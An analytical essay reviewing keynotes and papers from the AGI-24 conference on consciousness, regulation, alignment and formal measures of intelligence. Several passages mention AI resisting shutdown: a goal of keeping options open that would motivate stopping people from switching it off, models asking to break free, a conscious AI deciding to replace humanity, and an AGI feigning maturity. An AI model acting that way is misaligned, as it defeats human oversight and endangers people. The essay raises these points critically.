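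He wanted to describe care with category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the translations between them. His slides describe simpler things this way. A machine has possible inputs *A*, outputs *B* and internal states *S*. One function updates its state, *A* × *S* → *S*, and another produces its output, *S* → *B*. An agent that wants to reach a new state can delegate the job to such a machine, which outputs a task and waits for an outcome. The outcome can then change how the agents are connected, much as training changes the weights in a neural network.

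This describes delegation but not care, since a kind agent and a cruel one could delegate in the same way. Spivak presented care as an open problem. He did not know whether it belongs to individuals or passes between them, or whether people could manufacture it. He said money was the closest thing to a measure of care, but a very poor one. He has also moved towards safety work. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists him on a team that applies related mathematics in a research programme called Safeguarded AI.

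### Koch: a computer would feel nothing

Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, spoke by video after Hanson. He argued that intelligence and consciousness are different, and that today's computers cannot be conscious whatever software they run. He relied on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of a physical system.

To apply the theory, a researcher works out how far a system's present state determines its past and future states, and how much of this would be lost if someone cut the system into parts. Suppose two lamps go on or off every second, and each copies what the other did a second ago. The present state of the pair then fixes its next state completely, which is two bits of information. If someone cuts the wires and feeds each lamp a random signal, a lamp's present state no longer gives any information about its next one,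 so both bits are lost. But if each lamp had repeated its own last state, cutting the wires would lose nothing, and the lamps would count as two separate things under the theory. The actual measure, Φ (phi), is more complicated, but it also depends on what the whole does beyond its parts, and according to the theory, a higher value means more consciousness.

In a computer, the relevant parts are physical components such as transistors. A program that simulated the lamps would store their states as numbers, and the processor would fetch and rewrite them in turn, so no two parts of the chip would need to act on each other as the lamps do. The chip also has the same wiring whether it runs a spreadsheet or a simulated brain. Koch said the chip's causal power would therefore "always be minuscule".

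He compared this to simulating a black hole, which doesn't bend spacetime around the computer. In the same way, he argued, an AI could imitate a person's inner life very convincingly and still feel nothing. He allowed that other kinds of hardware might be conscious, such as quantum computers or neuromorphic computers, whose circuits are physically arranged more like a brain.

The analogy does not hold for every simulation, because a simulated calculator really adds and a chess program makes real chess moves. Koch's opponents think consciousness is more like adding than like gravity, and the black hole example cannot show that they are wrong. Koch has to answer them from the theory, which identifies consciousness with physical causal power.

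Koch also has clinical evidence that intelligence and consciousness are separate. In the abstract of a talk at MIT, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, he points to case studies in which intelligence and self-monitoring depend on the front of the cortex and conscious experience on the back. In Seattle he cited a new study suggesting that up to 100,000 unresponsive patients in the United States might have some consciousness. Many such patients die after doctors withdraw critical care. Koch has a financial interest in Intrinsic Powers, a company developing a device to detect consciousness in them. These patients are good evidence that someone can be conscious without showing it, but much weaker evidence that a machine could show every sign of consciousness without being conscious.

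Koch is more cautious about testing machines than his keynote suggests. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Consciousness at the Core of the Cosmos*, he says there is no universal answer yet on how to test a device that claims an inner life, and that for computers the answer depends on background assumptions. According to an essay in Scientific American, rival theories of consciousness imply opposite conclusions about machines, so experiments that favour one theory in human brains would also affect the case for conscious AI.

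### Bach: consciousness as software

Bach suggested in his keynote that consciousness could be a kind of software running on the brain. He called his position "cyber animism", after the belief in many cultures that spirits inhabit nature. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach* (2024), he thought nature might be full of self-organising software agents, and wondered whether plants or whole ecosystems ran something like human consciousness.

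Bach explained the reasoning at more length in Organism.earth's *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness* (2025). Software is a causal pattern. It obeys physics but also controls what happens physically, and it keeps working if someone swaps one transistor for another. Bach thinks minds are like this, since a brain that loses a neuron can train another to take over. Other cells exchange signals too, so he thinks evolution should have produced self-organising software throughout the body, which gets trillions of cells to behave as one organism. He says this software is what earlier cultures called a spirit.

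This contradicts Koch, who thinks the causal power belongs to the hardware. Bach thinks a pattern can have causal power of its own. His example is money, which has moved from coins to computer accounts and still affects what people do. But Bach does not believe that every program is conscious. He thinks software must organise itself to be an agent, and probably must also measure its relationship to its surroundings to experience anything. They could therefore agree that a spreadsheet feels nothing, but disagree about a future self-organising program on the same laptop.

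Bach's account explains how a system might hold together and act as one, but it is less clear why such a system would feel anything. Money, for example, has causal power but presumably no feelings. Bach replies that neurons do not feel anything either, and that experience belongs to the mind, the pattern that represents itself as a person. This reply locates experience in the mind but does not explain how to recognise it.

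The California Institute for Machine Consciousness, where Bach works, is trying to make the idea testable. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) proposes to build a simple simulated world, fill it with small neural networks that predict their surroundings and send each other messages, and watch whether they develop a shared model of themselves. If they did, the experiment would show how a self-model can arise without anyone designing it. A follower of Koch could accept that result and still deny that the simulation felt anything.

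Judging by the video's chapter times, Bach spent less than two minutes of his keynote on the ethics of conscious AI and suffering. He returned to the subject in July 2025 in a talk at Festival der Zukunft, *Are AIs already conscious?* Its abstract describes models whose output appears to show distress and even includes requests to break free, and leaves open whether the models are becoming sentient. Such output is poor evidence either way, because LLMs are trained on text in which people describe their own distress.

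The dispute matters especially for Hanson's plan. If Koch is right, a baby AGI on an ordinary computer would lose nothing if someone switched it off. If Bach is right, Hanson might be creating something that wants to live and can suffer if it is kept from living. Hanson and colleagues doubt that their near-term prototypes will have real subjective awareness, but they want guidelines on the moral status of later systems. They also cite an earlier experiment, co-authored by Goertzel, that used Φ to measure consciousness in a cognitive system while it read and conversed. Koch could object that no one can learn about the hardware by measuring the software.

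According to *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence*, Bach has said that only love, not coercion, can keep AI aligned in the long run, and that this requires a self-aware system. Even if Koch is right that such a machine would feel nothing, reliably simulated love might protect people just as well, because their safety depends more on whether the machine acts with care than on whether it feels care.

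### Marcus's rules for AI companies

Marcus was concerned with harm that AI was already doing. His keynote shared its title with his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which came out a month later. In the keynote, he complained of moral decline in the industry and a rush to release products without adequate safeguards. In the book, he argues that AI companies expect the public to bear the costs of misinformation and voice-cloning crimes "without them paying a nickel" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*).

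Marcus told Hoffmann that technical faults in LLMs become moral ones, because an LLM cannot reliably follow an instruction such as "don't lie" or "don't discriminate". In Seattle he proposed that companies disclose their training data and full test results, that independent auditors check their systems, and that national and global agencies oversee development and release. He had already proposed these agencies in slides from about 2023, where he also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves.

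Governments have since adopted some of these proposals. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to commission an independent audit, so the public still depends heavily on the companies' own accounts.

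Some later proposals are stricter. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, wants binding safety standards and the equivalent of clinical trials before release, according to Digital Watch's *Town Hall*. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture". Marcus's warning gives some reason to take the charge seriously, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But Marcus also asked for outside testing, and it would be odd to reject it because a company now agrees.

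The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which is close to what Marcus wanted within one region. His global agency is much further off. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments in August 2025, but neither can inspect a company or stop a product.

Marcus argues that regulation can encourage innovation in safety, in response to critics who say it slows innovation. The Deep View quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, who expects laws to create a market for services such as auditing. But audits are only as good as the standard the auditors apply, and if Marcus is right about LLMs, disclosure would reveal their unreliability without fixing it.

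### Goertzel's case for decentralised AGI

Goertzel is more sceptical of regulation. His interview with Faggella, in *Ben Goertzel*, is titled "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good". He told Shapira that he would like a rational and democratic world government to set the pace of AGI, but does not expect one within the next few years. He thinks the realistic choice is between many groups around the world having their own AGI and a few leaders, such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, each controlling a powerful one. He prefers the first, and SingularityNET's network is meant to let an AGI run without a central owner.

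Spreading AGI widely raises the risk of catastrophe. If 100 groups each had an independent 1% chance of causing one with it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Goertzel argues that superintelligent systems would cooperate closely, because agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that hide them. He calls a network of such systems a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind. But this argument applies only after superintelligence. Before then, when he thinks rogue systems are more likely, people would still be using their AGIs against one another, and his case for spreading AGI widely rests on the judgement that a few rival governments would do worse.

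Goertzel also has a stake in the outcome. Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, and he said yes, because he thought his own group would reach AGI first. A cryptocurrency token helps pay for his projects, and the tokens in circulation were worth about $541 million at the time of the interview. He does not trust OpenAI or Google to put human benefit ahead of profit, and has planned a new venture, OpenBGI, with a for-profit and a nonprofit arm. He hopes to write the agreements between the two arms so that the for-profit cannot push the nonprofit aside once AGI arrives.

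## What the papers said about safety and about measuring intelligence

Reviewers accepted 25 of the 55 papers submitted to AGI-24, and only about a quarter of those are about safety, ethics or trust. Springer published the accepted papers a month before the conference as volume 14951 of its Lecture Notes in Computer Science, edited by Kristinn Thórisson, Peter Isaev and Arash Sheikhlar. The theme was "Understanding Artificial General Intelligence", and most of the papers are about reasoning, learning, cognitive architectures or mathematics.

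### Sessions and prizes

The computer science bibliography dblp lists all eighteen papers on the conference schedule in the volume (*17th AGI 2024*, 2024). The volume's other seven papers, including Zarathustra Goertzel's five-page "Beneficial AGI: Care and Collaboration Are All You Need", had no slot in the six paper sessions. Two others of the seven, by Howard Schneider and Maxim Tarasov, appear among the AGI Conference's *Accepted posters*.

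The session names are a poor guide to the papers' contents. Two of the three papers under "AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics" are mainly about how machines should reason, while the papers on existential risk and alignment were in "Consciousness, Creativity, and Trust". The organisers limited regular papers to ten pages including references, and short papers to four (AGI Conference, *Call for Papers*, 2024), which left little room for experiments.

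The AGI Society lists four prizes for 2024:

| Prize | Winners | Paper | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil Prize, best AGI paper | Arash Sheikhlar and Kristinn Thórisson | Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy | $1,250 |
| AGI Society Prize, best paper | Leonard Eberding, Jeff Thompson and Kristinn Thórisson | Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation | $1,000 |
| Springer Prize, best paper | James Oswald, Thomas Ferguson and Selmer Bringsjord | A Universal Intelligence Measure for Arithmetical Uncomputable Environments | $1,000 |
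| OpenCog Foundation, best student paper | Michael Timothy Bennett | Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence | $250 |

Thórisson chaired the conference and co-wrote two of the four winning papers. Sheikhlar, another of the volume's editors, co-wrote one. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they make the prizes weaker evidence that outsiders approved of the work.

### Consciousness as a safety measure

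In *Clipping the Risks*, Izak Tait and Joshua Bensemann (2024) propose making AGI safer by making it conscious. They start from Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AGI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity in the process. They argue that an unconscious machine could never give up such a goal, because it values everything else only as a means to that goal. A conscious machine, they say, would have feelings about what it experiences, including the goal itself, and might come to value something else more.

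They put these feelings on a scale from 0, entirely negative, to 1, entirely positive. The value the machine places on a thing is a weighted average over its experiences of that thing. Suppose an AGI has met people three times, valued the meetings at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its value for people is then 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04, or 0.67. If its goal is making paperclips and it values that at 0.6, it now values people more than its goal and could change the goal accordingly.

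But nothing in this calculation requires consciousness. A spreadsheet can take a weighted average, and Tait and Bensemann themselves allow that a valence might be just a mathematical value. If programmers can give an unconscious machine the same flexibility, the argument for making it conscious fails.

They also put the probability of doom at exactly 1 for the unconscious paperclip maker and somewhere between 0 and 1 for a conscious AGI. The 1 comes from the thought experiment, which assumes a machine that is certain to kill everyone. The paper has no experiment that could estimate the risk from unconscious AI in general, so the two figures don't show how much consciousness would reduce that risk.

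Flexible goals can also change for the worse. Tait and Bensemann accept that a conscious AGI might come to dislike humanity, or might manipulate its own feelings instead of doing anything useful. They hope it would develop empathy, since it would have to work out what people want in order to keep its dealings with them pleasant. But it could understand what people want without caring about them, as a con artist does.

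*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites similar arguments from psychology. Michael Graziano argues that human empathy depends on subjective experience, and other researchers hold that a machine cannot have empathy unless it can suffer. On that view, protecting people would require developers to create something that can suffer, a drawback that Tait and Bensemann do not discuss.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues the opposite, that AI would be safer if people could prove it was not conscious. An AI that knew it felt nothing would have less reason to resist people for its own sake. A conscious AI, or one that believed it was conscious, might decide that its own welfare mattered so much that morality required it to replace humanity. It could then do terrible harm while following its moral principles perfectly. Proving that an AI is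 not conscious would be difficult, since Koch and Bach could not agree on whether software can be conscious.

### Communities and trust

Piotr Boltuc proposed a human-AGI *Gemeinschaft*, a German word sociologists use for a community held together by personal ties and a shared life, like a family or village, rather than by contracts and self-interest. His title on the schedule described this as "the Alignment Solution", which became the more modest "a Solution to the Alignment Problem" in the published volume.

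The title suggests that people should live with an AGI as a fellow member of a community, which would be different from controlling it from outside. Communities teach people to consider one another, but they also rely on members needing each other and minding disapproval. An AGI that could manage alone might not need people or mind their disapproval, so the weakest step in the argument is from human communities to ones that include an AGI.

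Mossakowski and Grass (2026) have since defended a related idea in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. They think alignment research relies too heavily on control and containment, and want people to raise an AGI somewhat like a child, reducing their control as it develops. It is hard to decide when to give up control, because an AGI that was only pretending to be mature would also seem ready.

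Craig Kaplan (2023) argues in a short video, *Surviving AI, Episode 13 Short*, that a collective intelligence network of humans and AI agents is both the fastest and the safest path to AGI. Kaplan runs iQ Company, an AGI business, and previously founded PredictWallStreet, which used AI to power a hedge fund, according to the podcast *AI and You*. *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (Kaplan, 2024), a company white paper from the month before the conference, divides safety into problems of transparency, design and alignment, and proposes using machine learning to train and customise the autonomous agents.

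People can read the messages between agents in a network more easily than the inside of one large neural network. The agents can also catch each other's mistakes, but this works best when the mistakes are independent, and agents built on the same underlying model may all make the same one. Another limit is that a group's values can't be tested against a market, as its forecasts soon can be in finance, where Kaplan has a background.

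*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in 2026, presents intelligence as collective and argues that future progress will depend on systems of people and AI agents. It cites findings that advanced models reason more accurately by simulating several agents internally. It also treats conflict and governance within such systems as problems that institutions still have to solve, so it supports Kaplan's forecast of how AI will develop more strongly than it supports his claim that this route is safe.

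Arisa Yasuda's paper with Maruyama, *Human-Robot Trust in the Age of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), considers care robots as an answer to ageing populations and labour shortages in countries such as Japan. It analyses different forms of trust between people and robots, and derives ethical design principles meant to make the robots more trustworthy and easier to integrate into society. These two aims can conflict, because a friendly voice may lead a lonely patient to trust a robot that drops people. Chiba University's later *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports that people are generally open to home-care robots if they see them as beneficial to society, but this doesn't settle the conflict, because it concerns people's willingness to accept the robots, not the robots' safety.

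### Planning by argument

The prize-winning paper *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) has the most concrete method in the two sessions. A machine plans by starting from its goal and working backwards through causes until it reaches something it can do now. At each step it looks for an "attack", a reason why that step might fail, and then for a counterattack that would remove that reason. It accepts the plan once it has answered every attack it can find.

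Their example is an agent that sets out for a water hole to avoid thirst. On the path it notices a dark shape that could be a snake it saw earlier. This casts doubt on one assumption, that the path is safe, so the agent keeps the rest of the plan and deals with the new problem by throwing a stone at the shape. If the shape does not move, the agent concludes that it is not a snake and walks on.

If someone asks the agent why it threw the stone, it can answer from the same graph of arguments that it used to decide. This is useful for safety, because an explanation that a system composes afterwards may have little to do with what caused the action. But the agent can report its reasoning accurately and still have reasoned badly. Some snakes keep still when a stone lands nearby, and an agent that does not know this would explain its decision clearly and still be bitten. The method protects only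 against dangers that the agent's causal models include.

Thórisson's architecture AERA could already reason backwards from a goal, but it could not yet handle conflicting goals or competing ways to reach the same goal. The team was still adding the argument method. They had adapted existing software to display the argument graphs, but the paper reports no test of how well an agent plans with them.

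### Meaning and independence

In *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*, Thórisson and Talevi (2024) ask what it takes for something to matter to a machine. They distinguish this from understanding words. If a parrot utters a violent threat, a listener understands the sentence but is not frightened, because a parrot cannot carry out the threat.

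In their theory, a piece of information gets its meaning in steps. The agent combines it with what it knows about the present situation, predicts what will happen, updates its goals and makes plans to reach them. Suppose a passenger points out a pedestrian to a machine that is driving a car. The machine predicts a collision, adopts the goal of preventing one and plans to brake. The pedestrian means something to the machine only if a chain of reliable causal models connects what the machine perceives to its top-level goals.

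The paper describes the theory's existing implementation as rudimentary and includes no results from it. It concludes that meaning and autonomy are two aspects of the same thing. This follows largely from its definitions, which base meaning on an agent's own goals and plans, and treat autonomy as acting on its own knowledge without having to "call home" to a designer or teacher.

For a paper in a safety session, the paper has surprisingly little about where good goals come from. Avoiding harm to others "may be" one of the driver's goals, but the theory would apply equally to a driver who wanted to hit the pedestrian. Thórisson and Talevi also say that an intelligent agent has an implicit goal of keeping as many choices open as it can. Like Hanson's desire to live, that goal would give the agent a reason to stop people from switching it off.

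### The Legg–Hutter measure

Two of the prize papers are about what it means for one machine to be more intelligent than another. Both respond to a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who set it out at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce.

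Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Complex | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.33, and B scores about 0.26. A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, although B is perfect in the complex environment and A is nearly useless there.

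Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The objection is good if the measure is meant to help us assess useful machines. Describing a hospital as an environment would take a very long program, so an agent's performance there would hardly affect its score.

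No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Researchers can estimate the score by sampling environments, but the estimate then depends on how they sample. The formula also makes no deduction for an agent's previous training, and that deduction is central to Chollet's definition.

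### Environments that no computer can produce

Oswald, Ferguson and Bringsjord extended the measure to some environments outside Legg and Hutter's sum. An example is a quiz that shows an agent a computer program and rewards the agent for correctly saying whether the program will ever stop. Anyone running the program can see if it has stopped, but a program that is still running might stop later or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no general method can always tell which, so no computer could mark every answer in the quiz.

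Mathematicians handle such problems by imagining an oracle, a device that gives the right answer. With an oracle for whether programs stop, a short program can run the quiz by consulting the oracle, comparing the answers and giving the reward. That program has a length, so the quiz can have a weight like any other environment. Harder problems need stronger oracles, and the "arithmetical" problems in the paper's title are those that fit into a hierarchy in which each level includes problems the level below can't solve.

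*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) had called the computable environments the largest interesting class, but there is at least one good reason to include uncomputable ones. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score but is itself uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing even one other AIXI agent therefore falls outside the class for which the theory guarantees that AIXI will learn to predict well.

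The extension matters much less for real machines. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI's optimality already covers every physically possible environment if a computer could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Even if that assumption is false, an experiment would struggle to show it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that finite experiments, which include every intelligence test, cannot determine how strong an oracle is.

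### Bennett's objection to software superintelligence

Legg and Hutter need a reference computer to measure the length of a program. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they "simply pick one" and keep it fixed, because switching to another changes every length by no more than a constant number of bits. But the weight depends exponentially on the length, so a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of 1,024. If another computer needed 5 bits for the simple environment in the table and 2 for the complex one, A's score would fall to about 0.15 and B's would rise to about 0.34, making B the more intelligent agent by this measure even though neither agent had changed.

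Hibbard had already shown in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that the measure is biased unless something constrains the choice of computer. Jan Leike and Hutter himself later found that the problem "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI". When an agent only predicts a sequence, a badly chosen computer causes a limited number of errors. An agent that acts also affects what it sees, so if it starts out convinced that a door leads to disaster, it may never open the door and find out whether it does.

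Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, an early version of his prize paper, argues more broadly that no one can say how well a piece of software performs without specifying the machine that interprets it. If *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the machine and *f*₃ the world the software acts in, the result is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), which depends on *f*₂ as well as *f*₁. He calls ignoring this "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. He argues that talk of a superintelligent program treats software as that kind of mind.

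Bennett proposes describing a system by its inputs and outputs, as part of its environment, and judging it by how well it generalises from few examples. He prefers the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. Suppose that in a robot's examples, the right objects to pick up were all red and round, and the wrong ones were neither. "Pick up red objects" and "pick up red, round objects" both fit, but the first is weaker because it also allows red objects of other shapes. A rule's weakness depends on what it allows, while its length depends on the language it is written in.

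Bennett proves that choosing the weakest rule gives the best chance of generalising, but only by assuming that all tasks are equally likely. This replaces Legg and Hutter's assumption that simple environments matter more. Bennett defends his assumption by arguing that an environment does not favour any goal over another. But the tasks people actually give to machines are far from a random sample of all possible tasks.

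From this he derives an upper limit on intelligence. Reaching it would take an unlimited vocabulary for describing the world, which no physical machine can have, and he concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. "More limited" follows if those theorists had AIXI in mind, but "safer" does not follow, because the proof does not show how far below the limit people are. A machine could fall far short of it and still be much more capable than any human. The objection about interpreters also does not rule out Goertzel's forecast that an AGI could quickly improve its own software, since engineers can specify the computer and measure the whole system running on it.

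Researchers still use simplicity in both theory and testing. *From AGI to ASI* still treats universal AI, the theory behind AIXI, as the upper limit on superintelligence, but acknowledges a significant gap between that theory and current AI practice. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes a test for superintelligence based on how well a model compresses data and predicts what comes next, with problems of increasing complexity. Like Legg and Hutter, they want to avoid questions that depend on human knowledge, but people can run their test on existing models.
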